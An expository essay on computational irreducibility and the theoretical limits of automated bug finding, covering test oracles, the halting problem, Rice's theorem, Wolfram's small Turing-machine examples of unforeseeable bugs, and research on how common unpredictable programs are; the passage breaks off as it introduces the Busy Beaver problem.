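# Computational irreducibility and the limits of automated bug finding

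## What a bug is and what it means to predict one

A software bug is a case where a program does something its specification rules out. Automated bug finding uses other programs to look for such cases. Some examine code without running it, some run it on many generated inputs and watch for failures, and some check mathematical proofs about it. The newest are language model agents, which are large language models that can read files, run programs and act on the results. All these tools have limits, some of which have been mathematically proven. Since the 1930s logicians have known that no single algorithm can answer certain questions correctly for every program. Computational irreducibility is the related but less settled idea that, for some processes, nobody can work out the outcome with substantially less computation than it takes to run them. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software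 designer who named it, argued in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026) that it makes some bugs impossible to foresee.

### Specifications and oracles

A program is a text of instructions that a computer can carry out. An input is the data it starts from, and a run is one execution on one input. The following function, in the programming language Python, divides some coins among some people:

```
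def share(coins, people):
    return coins // people
```

The double slash divides and rounds down to a whole number, so `share(10, 3)` returns 3. Whether that is right depends on what somebody wanted. If the specification is "return the most coins that everyone can get equally", 3 is correct. If it is "the shares must add up to the coins", the code has a bug, because three shares of 3 leave out one coin. On `share(10, 0)` Python stops with a division error, which is a bug under "never stop with an error" and correct under "refuse to divide coins among nobody". The code doesn't determine which specification applies. If we treat the program as its own specification, then, as Wolfram remarks, it just does what it does and cannot have a bug.

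A second program can also serve as the specification. Suppose a programmer translated `share` to Python from C, where whole-number division rounds toward zero. For a debt of 10 coins split among 3 people, C gives −3 and Python gives −4. If the translation was meant to keep the old behaviour, −4 is a bug, though neither number is wrong in itself.

To look for bugs automatically, a computer needs a way to judge each run, which testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines an oracle as a partial function from a record of a test (what the tester did to the system and how the system responded) to "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Because the function is partial, it may give no verdict on some runs. An oracle can come from a formal specification or from something that already exists, such as an earlier version of the program. It can also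 rest on general knowledge that applies to nearly all software, for instance that a crash is a fault. If none of these is available, a person has to judge the output.

Watching for crashes is convenient for automatic testing because it requires no knowledge of what the program is for. But a crash oracle accepts everything that does not crash, including the lost coin. Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The crash oracle is not sound. It is not always complete either, because some systems are supposed to crash. The survey's example is a system built to find crashes.

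Specifications have holes that nobody notices for years. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) gives the example of Markup, a tool for cropping images that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. Markup marked the unwanted part as cropped but left the data in place, so a user who cropped a card number out of a photograph might still have sent the number. Security researchers found the flaw in 2023. More computing power would not have exposed it sooner, because the specification did not require cropping to delete the data.

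### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Even with a complete specification and a perfect oracle, no program can correctly tell, for every other program, whether it has a bug. The simplest case is the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing told the computer scientist Christopher Strachey a proof in 1953. Strachey forgot the details but later found that the proof takes only a few lines, and he published it as a journal letter, "An impossible program" (Strachey, 1965).

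It goes like this. Suppose somebody has written a checker T that takes any program, always finishes, and answers "stops" or "runs for ever", always correctly. Now write a program P that begins by running T on P's own code. If T's answer is "stops", P goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", P stops at once. Either way T's answer about P is wrong, so no such T can exist. (A fully rigorous version has to spell out how P gets hold of its own code, but this is a technicality.)

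Predicting whether a program will crash is no easier than predicting whether it will stop. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A, discards its result and any error, and then divides by zero. B crashes if and only if A stops. A checker that could predict for every program whether it will crash would therefore solve the halting problem, which no checker can do.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Contains an if-statement" is a property of the text and is trivial to check. "Returns the square of its input" is a property of behaviour, and so is "meets this specification". Rice's theorem therefore covers bugs of every kind, provided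 that some programs meet the specification and some do not.

Both theorems apply only to a single method that must handle all programs, always finish and never err. The proof does not cover a method that gives up any of these requirements. If T answers "don't know" about P, for example, P halts, because it loops only on the answer "stops", and T has made no false statement. Practical tools routinely make such concessions. According to Böhme, an over-approximate analysis reports flaws that do not exist, while an under-approximate one misses real flaws.

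P is also built to defeat one particular checker, T. A different checker, or a person, may well be right about it. If T's answer is "runs for ever", anyone who runs P will see it stop. So the theorems don't show that any particular program is impossible to check, and automatic tools have proved that certain device-driver routines in Windows always return. Neither theorem shows how many of the programs people actually write are hard cases.

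Strictly, the theorems apply only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so one could in principle run a program until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state. This does not help much, because a memory of only a million bits has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

### Predicting, finding and excluding

Some undecidable questions can still be confirmed whenever the answer is yes, and whether a program crashes on some input is one of them. If a program has infinitely many possible inputs and crashes on at least one, a tester can find a crash by numbering the inputs and searching in rounds, running the first k inputs for k steps each in round k. If input 40 leads to a crash at its 900th step, for example, the search reaches it in round 900, after about 243 million steps in total. Every crash happens on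 some input after a finite number of steps, so the search eventually reaches it. The tester then has a witness, a concrete input that anyone can run again to see the crash.

On a program that never crashes, the same search runs forever and reports nothing. Even after a billion rounds without a crash, the next round could find one. No formula can compute, for every program, a number of rounds after which it is safe to stop, because searching up to that round would then decide whether the program ever crashes, which is undecidable. No single run can show that a program never crashes, so proving it requires an argument that covers all inputs at once.

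The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) is a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs would show whether the circuit is correct, but at tens of microseconds per multiplication, it would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor core that did a billion multiplications a second would need about seven months, and a thousand such cores about five hours. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2^128 pairs would take the same thousand cores about 10^19 years. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show such a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to look at its internal structure.

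In general, no finite run is a witness to an endless loop, because a run that has lasted an hour may stop in the next second. The exception is a program that takes no outside input and returns to exactly the same state. It will repeat forever, and a monitor can detect this, but a program that keeps using more memory may never repeat a state. A run that stops is a witness that the program stops on that input, but no run can be a witness for or against the claim that it stops on every input. Testers usually get around this by changing the specification from "must stop" to "must stop within ten seconds". A run that lasts longer than ten seconds is then a witness that the program breaks the new requirement, but not that it loops forever.

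People who talk about catching bugs often conflate predicting a failure, finding it, and excluding it. Anyone who reads `share` can predict, without running it, that it will fail when `people` is 0. Someone could also find the failure by running the function on many inputs until one of them sets `people` to 0. To exclude the failure, a programmer can add a line above the division that returns 0 whenever `people` is less than 1. The division then happens only when `people` is at least 1, so no whole-number input can cause a division by zero. This is an argument from the program's structure, the kind Dijkstra wanted, and it would hold even if nobody had ever run the function.

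Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A prediction made from reading code is only a suspicion until a run or a proof confirms it. A tester may find a bug that no reader would have predicted. A month of testing without a failure rules out very little if the inputs that trigger the bug are rare. Calling a bug unforeseeable means that no one could have predicted it, though testing might still find it.

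### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is mainly about prediction. *A New Kind of Science* (2002) introduces it with cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells whose colours are all updated at each step according to a fixed rule. Two of the book's three examples settle into simple repetitive patterns, and a formula gives the state of the row after any number of steps. Wolfram sees no formula for the third, and it appears that one has to trace every step. He calls a system computationally irreducible when there is no way to predict its behaviour except by going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. A rule that takes two steps at a time is no shortcut if each double step takes twice as much computation. Knowing the rules exactly does not provide a shortcut either. Wolfram suspects that the rules are often extremely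 simple and that the hard part is working out their consequences.

He expects this to be common because a predictor has to outrun the thing it predicts. According to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other's, so the predictor has no advantage. The principle is a hypothesis, not a theorem, and Wolfram writes only that even the third automaton "appears to be" irreducible. Irreducibility also differs from undecidability. Anyone can find out what the row of cells will look like after a million steps by running the automaton for that long, and the only issue is the amount of computation. Undecidability arises with questions that have no time limit, such as whether the pattern will ever die out.

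An irreducible process can still have features that are easy to predict, which Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility. Suppose a program scrambles a number through a million rounds of arithmetic and returns the last three digits. Perhaps nobody can tell what it will return for a given input without doing all the rounds. But the result is always between 0 and 999, so if the program uses it to pick an entry from a table of a thousand, no input can make it reach outside the table. This rules out one kind of bug completely without predicting the result. If the specification were instead "never return 500", there would be no obvious pocket to use, and nobody could name in advance an input that violates it. But if the results are as evenly spread as they look, a few thousand runs on random inputs would almost certainly find one.

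## Wolfram's argument that some bugs cannot be foreseen

In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram studies programs much smaller than commercial software. He argues that bugs already occur in programs this small, and he can run every program of a given size to see what it does. Most of his examples are Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that is on one cell at a time and in one of a few states. At each step, a fixed table determines, from the head's state and the digit under it, which digit the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. With three states and two digits, there are about three million possible tables.

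### Machines that almost add one

Wolfram writes a number n in binary on the tape, runs the machine, and reads the result when the head moves off to the right of where it started. One three-state machine returns n + 1 for every n from 0 to 6 but returns 9 for 7, so someone who saw only the first seven results would wrongly conclude that it computes n + 1.

Adding 1 in binary is a matter of carrying. The 1s at the end of the number become 0s and the 0 in front of them becomes a 1, so 0111 (seven) becomes 1000 (eight). The machine does this correctly while its head moves left, and the damage happens on the way back. Four table entries are enough to produce the effect:

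- State A, digit 1: write 0, move left, stay in A.
- State A, digit 0: write 1, move right, switch to B.
- State B, digit 0: leave it, move right, switch to C.
- State C, digit 0: leave it, move right, switch to A.

On input 7 the head starts in state A on the last digit. It turns three 1s into 0s, turns the 0 before them into a 1, and sets off to the right in state B. It crosses two 0s without changing them, but it reaches the last one in state A, and in state A a 0 becomes a 1. The tape now holds 1001, which is nine. If there are only one or two 0s to cross, the head leaves the tape before it gets back into state A, and the answer is right. (Wolfram's own table may differ in detail, since he describes the head as doing "little extra jigs" on its way back.)

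The failures come at every number whose binary form ends in 111, such as 7, 15 and 23. Wolfram writes these as n = 8k − 1 and gives the size of the error as 2^(e+3)/7, rounded down, where e is the number of times 2 divides k + 1. Taken literally, this is wrong for the very first failure. Input 7 has k = 1 and e = 1, which gives an error of 2, while the machine's error is 1. The formula works if k counts from 0, so that n = 8k + 7. Input 7 then has k = 0 and an error of 1, and input 15 has k = 1 and an error of 2. A simpler version uses m, the number of 1s at the end of n. The error is 2^m/7 rounded down, which is 0 whenever m is less than 3. The four-entry table gives the same errors:

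| Input | In binary | Correct answer | Machine's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 110 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 | 1111 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| 31 | 11111 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| 63 | 111111 | 64 | 73 | 9 |

The essay's opening example is surprising but not irreducible. Once someone has examined how the program works, a one-line formula gives its output for every input. The bug is also easy to find by testing. One number in eight triggers it, so thirty random inputs would catch it about 98% of the time.

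Other machines add 1 correctly for longer before they fail. One three-state machine is correct from 0 to 14, then returns 20 for 15 and fails at every number whose binary form ends in 1111. Of the roughly four billion four-state machines, more than nine million add 1 correctly, and one of the others is correct up to 62 but returns 72 for 63. Among machines that eventually fail, the latest first failure is at 3 for two states, 15 for three and 63 for four. These numbers are all 1s in binary, so the carry runs through every digit, and a tester who knew how carrying works would try them early.

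The same thing happens with other specifications. Wolfram found a machine whose outputs are all even until it returns 9 for input 32, and two machines that give the same output for every input until 27. When the specification only forbids using unlimited tape, one machine meets it for every input until 42, which makes it use more and more tape forever. Another shows no problem until input 151, which sends it into an endless loop.

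### Patterns that double

Wolfram's next examples are cellular automata with three colours, one of them white. Each starts with a block of n coloured cells on a white row, and the specification is that it must end with 2n coloured cells. It is easy to see that some rules will always do this. Others work for smaller values of n but then fail, first at n = 14 in one case, 24 in another and 32 in a third.

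One rule makes a complicated pattern that settles after about 9n steps, with random-looking variation. A picture of the whole process gives a clue to whether the rule will ever fail, but the settling times don't. The pattern is enclosed by a white boundary, which Wolfram calls the rind. The rule's table shows that the rind can only stay where it is or move left, so the pattern can never spread, though it could still go on changing forever inside the rind. But the cells there have only two colours, and on those colours the rule is identical to a well-known simpler automaton called rule 122. The rind keeps moving into the pattern unless all the cells inside become 0s (in rule 122's terms). In rule 122, a 0 with a 1 beside it always becomes a 1, so Wolfram concludes that the pattern can't die out. The automaton must therefore always settle, and it doubles every input.

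Wolfram has no such argument for another rule that looks much the same. It takes about 7.16n steps to settle, again with random-looking variation. He ran it for inputs up to 100,000 and it never failed, but nobody has found a way to tell whether it fails for some larger input.

### The argument step by step

From examples like these Wolfram argues to a general conclusion about software. In order, his steps are:

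1. Almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other's. This is the Principle of Computational Equivalence, and he applies it even to very small programs.
2. Such systems are therefore often computationally irreducible.
3. People hold in their minds some idea of what a program should do, and to fit there it has to be computationally simple.
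4. If someone could completely foresee what a program will do, there would be no point in running it. They could just write down the answer.
5. So a program worth running has some behaviour that nobody can foresee, and by the principle, where there is some there tends to be a lot.
6. Whether a program has any bugs is a question about infinitely many inputs, and a limited amount of computation settles only some of them.
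7. The program can therefore always do something that nobody expected. If this breaks the specification, it is a bug that nobody could have foreseen.

Wolfram's starting principle is a hypothesis, and how often people write irreducible programs is a separate open question. The argument also has a gap near the end, because being unable to rule out a bug doesn't mean that there is one. The automaton with no failure up to 100,000 may be correct. Wolfram's premises support only the claim that surprises might come, though he sometimes writes as if they were bound to.

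Wolfram's claim that bugs can be as rare as one can imagine is better supported, as a short construction shows. For any program A that needs no input, we can write a program B that, on input n, runs A for n steps, returns 0 if A stops at exactly the nth step, and otherwise returns n + 1. If A never stops, B correctly adds 1 to every number. If A does stop, B is wrong only when n is the number of steps A takes.

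One of Wolfram's examples, a short expression in combinators, would make a good A. Combinators are a minimal notation for computing by applying a few fixed rewriting rules. After 100,000 steps the expression is still growing and shrinking with no sign that it will ever stop, but it stops after 137,356,329 steps. A version of B built on this expression would add 1 correctly to every number except 137,356,329, and a million random tests on nine-digit numbers would have about one chance in 900 of hitting that number. As with the search for crashes, no formula can determine how far to test such programs.

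This much is a theorem, and it doesn't need the Principle of Computational Equivalence, but it only shows that such programs exist. Anyone who reads B's code will also see the line that returns 0 and can easily become suspicious. But nobody can foresee whether that line ever takes effect without running A or finding a clever argument about it.

Patterns in mathematics can also hold for a long time before they fail. Primes that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1 until the 23,338,590,792nd prime, when the second group first takes the lead. Wolfram thinks mathematicians mostly avoid such surprises because they choose questions that human reasoning can handle, that is, they work in pockets of computational reducibility. Programmers might do the same, but he doesn't pursue this.

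### Unpredictable outputs with predictable properties

Where there is irreducibility, Wolfram writes, nothing short of running the computation will determine what happens, and so we can't be sure what a program will do in a case we haven't run. This is true of the complete outcome. But a bug is a breach of a specification, and most specifications ask for much less than the complete outcome. Here is a function that sorts a list:

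```
def sort(a):
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        j = i
        while j > 0 and a[j-1] > a[j]:
            a[j-1], a[j] = a[j], a[j-1]
            j = j - 1
```

Predicting what this function will produce for a list of a million random numbers takes a great deal of work. The output of the fastest possible sorting program can't be predicted any faster than by running it, because a quicker way to predict the output would itself be a faster way to sort. Yet it is easy to show that this function's output is always in order. In each round, the function takes the next item and moves it left past everything larger. If the items before it were already in order, they are still in order with the new one among them. A single item is always in order, so the whole list is in order after the last round. Because the function only swaps items, it can't lose or add any. This proof covers every list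 of numbers, of any length.

This affects two steps in Wolfram's argument. He argues that a program whose behaviour we could completely foresee would not be worth running. But knowing exactly what a program does is different from having its output. We know that `share` divides and rounds down, and we still want a computer to do the dividing. He also writes that guaranteeing an irreducible program has no bugs would take an infinite number of facts. For sorting, two facts are enough: the output is in order, and it holds the same items as the input.

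Properties can help even when the specification is strict. Wolfram mentions the strictest kind, where an optimised program must give exactly the same results as the original. This can be provable even when the results are unpredictable. Suppose somebody speeds up the million-round scrambling program from earlier by replacing every multiplication by 2 with an addition of the number to itself. We can see that the two versions always agree without knowing any of their outputs.

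Wolfram concedes much of this. He says that wherever there is irreducibility, there are also pockets of reducibility, and if one of them matches the property we want, we may be able to know that the program has no bugs "at least with respect to these properties". In an earlier essay, *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says there are infinitely many pockets and expects AI to help find some of them. But he says there is no guarantee of a pocket for the particular property somebody cares about. That is fair, and the doubling automaton with no known argument illustrates it well. However, it supports only the much weaker conclusion that some programs worth running may have unforeseeable bugs, not that they always can.

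A provable property may also be very hard to see. In *A simple algorithm with no simple verification*, the mathematician László Csirmaz presents a simple sorting algorithm that is "evidently wrong" at first sight, proves that it is correct, and conjectures that it has no straightforward, transparent verification. If so, a reader could study a few lines of code for a long time and still judge them wrongly.

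The best support for Wolfram's side comes from standard theory. In *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, Pressler (2016) uses results from computability and computational complexity to argue that programs and complete understanding are fundamentally at odds. He adds that correctness requires complete understanding. The sorting proof above bears on this second claim, because it requires understanding every line of the function but not knowing what the function will return.

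### Proof and running

Wolfram also says that "we don't get any fundamental advantage" from looking for a proof instead of running the program, because both can take an unlimited amount of computation. Running the program means trying one input after another, while a proof search starts from axioms that describe the machine and derives one consequence after another until it reaches the desired statement.

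Seventeen two-state machines compute n + 1. They fall into three classes, and Wolfram produced a formal proof for each class using a theorem prover built into the Wolfram Language. The faulty machine from earlier can illustrate the idea if we repair it by making the head stay in state B on the way back. Every binary number ends in a 0 followed by m 1s, where m may be zero, if we count the blank tape in front of a number made up only of 1s as a 0. The head moves left and turns the m 1s into 0s. It then turns the 0 in front of them into a 1 and crosses the m 0s again without changing them. The result ends in a 1 followed by m 0s, which is what adding 1 should give. A formal version proves the case m = 0 and then shows that if the claim holds for one value of m, it holds for the next. This is mathematical induction, and it covers infinitely many inputs in a finite number of steps, which running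 the machine on one input after another could never do.

The two methods fail in different cases. Suppose the bug is one that a finite run can reveal, such as a wrong answer or a crash, and the proof system proves only true statements.

| The program | Trying inputs one after another | Searching for a proof that it has no bug |
|---|---|---|
| has a bug | ends with a witness | never ends |
| has no bug, and a proof exists | never ends | ends with a proof |
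| has no bug, and no proof exists | never ends | never ends |

Someone who doesn't know which kind of program they have can alternate between the two searches, running a few steps of each in turn. This always produces an answer unless the program is correct but the proof system can't prove it. Some such programs must exist, because otherwise the double search would decide for every program whether it had a bug of this kind, which the halting theorem rules out. A stronger set of axioms proves some of these programs correct, but never all of them. Endless loops are harder because, in general, no finite run can show that a program loops forever. Both searches can fail on a program that loops forever on some input, unless somebody adds a search for a proof that it loops.

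Wolfram is therefore right that nobody can put a limit on the effort in advance, whichever method they choose. But proof still has an advantage, since it can end the search in exactly the cases where testing can't. Elsewhere in the essay he says that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything computationally significant. Sorting seems a fair counterexample, unless "significant" is defined to exclude any program that can be proved correct.

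It remains unclear how long the proofs get for software that people use. In a question-and-answer session in May, Wolfram (2026) said he suspected "quite a cliff" between what can be verified and what is hopeless, but he did not say where it lies. There is some reason to think that most ordinary software can be verified. Andrew Helwer, who works with TLA+, a language for writing formal specifications, says that proving systems correct generally takes many tedious steps but little deep mathematics. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer (2026) also says that automated theorem proving improved astonishingly in the summer of 2026.

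### Which bugs AI can find

Wolfram divides bugs into two kinds by origin. Many are ordinary human slips, such as counting one too many or overlooking that one part of a program depends on another. Modern AI systems, he says, are typically quite good at finding these because they follow familiar patterns. The deeper kind arises "from the very nature of computation itself" and follows no human pattern. It could appear in a program that nobody wrote, such as one a computer found by trying all the possibilities. He made the same point in the May session about language models that find security flaws. He thought they were recognising typical mistakes more than following complicated logic into unusual cases, though he called this impression "a bit anecdotal".

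Wolfram (2025) also said, at a session the previous October, that language models can't run code themselves any more than people can run it in their heads, and have to call an outside tool. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) said they have been most useful in his own mathematical work for mining what people have already written and making connections within it.

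Wolfram also describes an experiment in *Can AI Solve Science?*. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution. He gave the network the first half of each pattern and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were usually right where the pattern was simple, but only vaguely right where it was complicated. Wolfram points out that an AI that could run the automaton's rule would predict everything, but it would have to do the computation.

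That exception matters because language model agents can run programs. The machine that turns 7 into 9 has a bug of the deeper kind, since Wolfram found it by going through all the three-state machines and no programmer made a slip. An agent that ran it on the first ten numbers would find the bug at once, but it would have no easier time with program B than anyone else. So whether a bug matches a human pattern seems to matter less than whether an input that triggers it can be reached with little computation, or whether an argument can settle the question.

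Wolfram gives no figures for how many real bugs could not have been foreseen. His examples all come from tiny machines or mathematics, not from software that people use. He says his company's quality assurance team has handled more than half a million bugs over four decades, most of them now fixed. A count of how many of those did not come from human error would be much better evidence than examples from Turing machines.

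### His advice to programmers

Wolfram says the best protection against bugs is a well-designed language, since nobody can understand everything a useful program does. Such a language has building blocks that do things people want and can understand. These contain most of the irreducible computation, so the programmer's own code is short and easy to follow. In his experience, the short program in the Wolfram Language is the one that does what you want, and extra complexity usually brings bugs.

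Wolfram designed this language, and his company sells it. In May, he told another audience that people pay for his main products, and that his company can give a lot of code away because users will get a Wolfram engine to run it (Wolfram, 2026). *All by Date*, the index of his essays, shows that he launched Version 15 of the language five weeks before he published the essay on bugs. His advice may still be right, but he supports it only with his own experience and doesn't compare the language's programs with those in other languages.

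Some other languages give firmer protection against bugs by refusing to compile a program that could break certain rules. Rust, for example, does this for many memory errors, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the programmer understood the code. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, calls this raising the floor beneath every program. (He too is promoting a project, Hydro, which applies the same idea to programs spread over many computers.) It works for universal properties, which every program should have. Somebody still has to test or prove that a particular program follows its own rules, such as "every voter can only vote once". Wolfram mentions type checking, the most common form of this protection, only briefly, saying that it catches at least the most obvious errors but somewhat reduces flexibility.

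He also advises programmers to look inside a program while it runs, and the essay gives evidence that this helps. For the doubling automaton with the rind, the settling times looked random and gave no reason for confidence, but a picture of every step showed the boundary, which led to the proof. This is harder with ordinary software, because many parts of a program often share and change the values its behaviour depends on, so it is difficult to isolate one piece and watch it. Wolfram says that in his language even tiny fragments of a program can run by themselves.

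## How common unpredictable programs are

Wolfram's argument depends on irreducible programs being common. Mathematicians have proved that some tasks have no substantial shortcut, but nobody has proved that this is true of most programs. The best evidence comes from people who tried to predict the behavior of every program of a certain small size.

### A definition precise enough for proofs

To prove anything about irreducible processes, we have to define what counts as doing the same work as the process. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) allows for near copies, because requiring a predictor to pass through every state of the process would be too strict. For example, a program could compute every row of an automaton with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would pass through different states but save no work.

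Their definition concerns a function f from whole numbers to whole numbers. For an automaton, f(n) could be row n written as a number.

- An enumerating machine for f is a Turing machine that, given n, writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). T(n) stands for the number of steps that the most efficient one takes.
- A machine approximates an enumerating machine if it writes down a series of intermediate results in order, and one fixed correction program can turn them into f(1), f(2) and so on. Each correction may take only a negligible share of T(n)/n, the average time per value.
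- f is irreducible if every machine that computes f approximates an enumerating machine.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if f is irreducible, no machine computes f(n) faster than the best enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. (Constant factors don't count because a standard theorem lets anyone make a Turing machine ten or a hundred times faster by building a more elaborate one.) Any machine that computes f produces intermediate results that the correction program can turn into values of f. Running the corrections along the way gives an enumerating machine, which needs at least about T(n) steps. The n corrections take a negligible share of those steps, so the original machine must also need at least about T(n).

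Some automata can clearly be predicted without simulating every step. If an automaton starts from a single black cell and its pattern spreads by one cell on each side per step, computing every row up to the millionth takes about a trillion cell updates. But in the automaton called rule 158, each row is a simple repeating pattern, so we can write down the millionth directly in about two million steps. Zwirn and Delahaye know of no such shortcut for rule 30, which makes a random-looking pattern.

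They left open the problem of proving that any particular function is irreducible, and offered as candidates the powers of 2 in decimal, the factorials, the nth prime, and rules 30 and 110. The first three have shortcuts. To get 2 to the power of a million, we can square about twenty times instead of doubling a million times, and with fast multiplication this takes far less work than writing out all the smaller powers. Zwirn (2013) later made the same point about powers of 3 in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, and noted that the factors of a factorial can be multiplied in any order. Mathematicians have counted the primes below 10^28 without listing them, using methods that also find the nth prime. For rules 30 and 110, the only evidence of irreducibility is that nobody has found a shortcut.

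Zwirn's later paper also loosens the time limit on the correction program, since the earlier limit might not have left the program time to write down its answer. It adds a weaker notion for functions that are irreducible only on infinitely many inputs, such as a function that returns 1 for even numbers but is irreducible on odd ones. This notion suits software better, since a program can be easy to predict on most inputs and very hard to predict on the rest.

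### Tasks that provably take time

The time hierarchy theorem proves that there are cases of a simpler kind, tasks that no method can do much faster. In one version, a machine can answer certain yes-or-no questions in about n² log² n steps, where n is the length of the input, but no machine can answer them in n² steps or any constant multiple of n².

The proof is Strachey's trick with a clock added. Build a program D that works as follows:

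1. D reads the text of a program M, which is n characters long.
2. D runs M on M's own text, but allows itself only n² log² n steps in total.
3. If M answers in time, D gives the opposite answer. If time runs out, D answers "no".

Now suppose that some program R always gives the same answer as D but needs only 5n² steps. Running another program step by step multiplies the number of steps by about log n, so D needs roughly a constant times n² log n steps to run R. This is less than D's limit if R's text is long enough, and we can make the text as long as we like by adding a comment. D therefore finishes running R on R's own text and gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. The same argument works with any number in place of 5.

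Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that a universal machine, which takes the text of any program and runs it, cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n. This matters for bug finding because it means no general tool can take any program and any input and report the result much sooner than running the program would.

The theorem doesn't show that such tasks are common. Its proof constructs one artificial question for each time limit, and D is designed only to give different answers from fast programs. Even D may be easy for most inputs. For instance, most strings of characters aren't valid programs, and D could answer "no" to these at once. At the opposite extreme, Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, there is a much faster one. Zwirn notes that these problems are artificial too.

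The Principle of Computational Equivalence would imply that almost all programs whose behavior isn't obviously simple are unpredictable, rather than only some of them. But it is a conjecture, and neither the definition of irreducibility nor the hierarchy theorem implies it. Even for rule 110, the best-understood example, the proven result is weaker. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so some questions about some starting rows are undecidable. His proof doesn't imply that rule 110 is hard to predict from a single black cell or from a typical row.

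### Outrunning small machines

If nobody can prove how common irreducibility is, one can still look for faster ways to get the results of many machines and count the failures. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) reports such a test on all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols, using a tape with a right-hand end. A machine stops when its head runs off that end. Each machine ran on the inputs 0 to 20, for up to 1,000 steps per input.

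Some runs hadn't finished by then, which left gaps in the lists of results. To fill them, the experimenters used a Mathematica function that looks for a formula that fits a sequence of numbers. If a machine had returned 3, 6, 9, 12, nothing, 18 and 21, the function would fill the gap with 15. They did the same with the running times and tape use, then let the machines run longer to check the predicted values.

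The researchers tested the predictor on 1,684 machines, after removing one of each pair that do the same thing. In the first round, the predictor was wrong about 45 machines, and for another 108 the longer runs produced values it hadn't predicted. In the second round, they ran the machines for up to two million steps and based the predictions on later values in each list. The predictor then failed on only eight machines, about 0.5%. These had the longest runs and the largest outputs, and one needed 894,481,409 steps to finish.

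The eight failures don't show that those machines are irreducible, because at least one of them has a shortcut that the predictor missed. That machine returns 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223 and so on. In binary, 21 is 10101, which is two copies of 10 followed by a single 1. The value 1367 is four copies of 10 followed by three 1s, and 1398111 is eight copies followed by five. Each value in between is twice the one before it, plus 1. All the values printed in the paper fit this rule. The predictor worked with decimal numbers, and Zenil and colleagues warn that converting binary outputs to decimal can hide simple patterns.

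They also tested a sample of 56 million of the roughly 4.3 billion four-state machines. From these they kept the ones whose first results matched a function that some smaller machine computes, which favours simple behaviour. Of the 30,955 kept machines that had gaps to fill, the predictor failed on 69, and for 40 of those it filled a gap with a wrong value. In one case, given sixteen correct running times, it predicted 45,925 for the next, but the true value was 43,739.

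For three-state machines, the first eight results were enough to tell apart any two functions that differed on any of the 21 inputs. This depends on how the machine receives its input. Zenil and colleagues wrote the number x as a row of x + 1 ones. With binary input, as in Wolfram's essay, a three-state machine can add 1 correctly fifteen times before it fails, so checking the first eight results would miss the error.

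### Predicting less than everything

All these attempts aimed at exact results. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether an apparently irreducible automaton might become predictable if we ignore its details. Their method, called coarse-graining, replaces each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell and looks for a new rule that the blocks obey. If the new rule always gives the same blocks as running the original and then grouping its cells, we can follow the blocks without tracking the original cells. We can check this by trying every case, because a block's next state depends only on nearby cells, which can be coloured in only finitely many ways.

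A program's coarse behaviour can be predictable even when its details are not. Imagine a cellular automaton in which white cells always stay white and coloured cells always stay coloured, but the coloured cells switch between red and blue in a pattern too complicated to predict. Someone who can't tell red from blue sees a picture that never changes, and can predict it exactly.

Zwirn reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found predictable large-scale properties in some automata that seemed irreducible. He adds that the predictions don't cover the small-scale details, and that some automata, such as rule 30, seem impossible to coarse-grain.

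The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more generally in *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022) that irreducibility rules out only predictions that are both completely precise and completely certain. A process that is unpredictable by that standard may be quite predictable by lower ones. Take the program from earlier that scrambles a number and returns its last three digits. If the results are evenly spread, someone who predicts "not 500" will be right 999 times in 1,000 without running the program.

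Ruling out a bug requires certainty but often not precision, because it is enough to know that the result stays within the table's bounds. A guess that is right 99.9% of the time can't rule out a bug, but a tester can use it to estimate how many runs it should take to find a failure.

### The fifth busy beaver

The largest complete census of small programs comes from the Busy Beaver game, a puzzle that the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. Some n-state, two-symbol Turing machines run forever when they start on a tape full of 0s, and the others stop. The goal is to find S(n), the largest number of steps that any of those that stop takes. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

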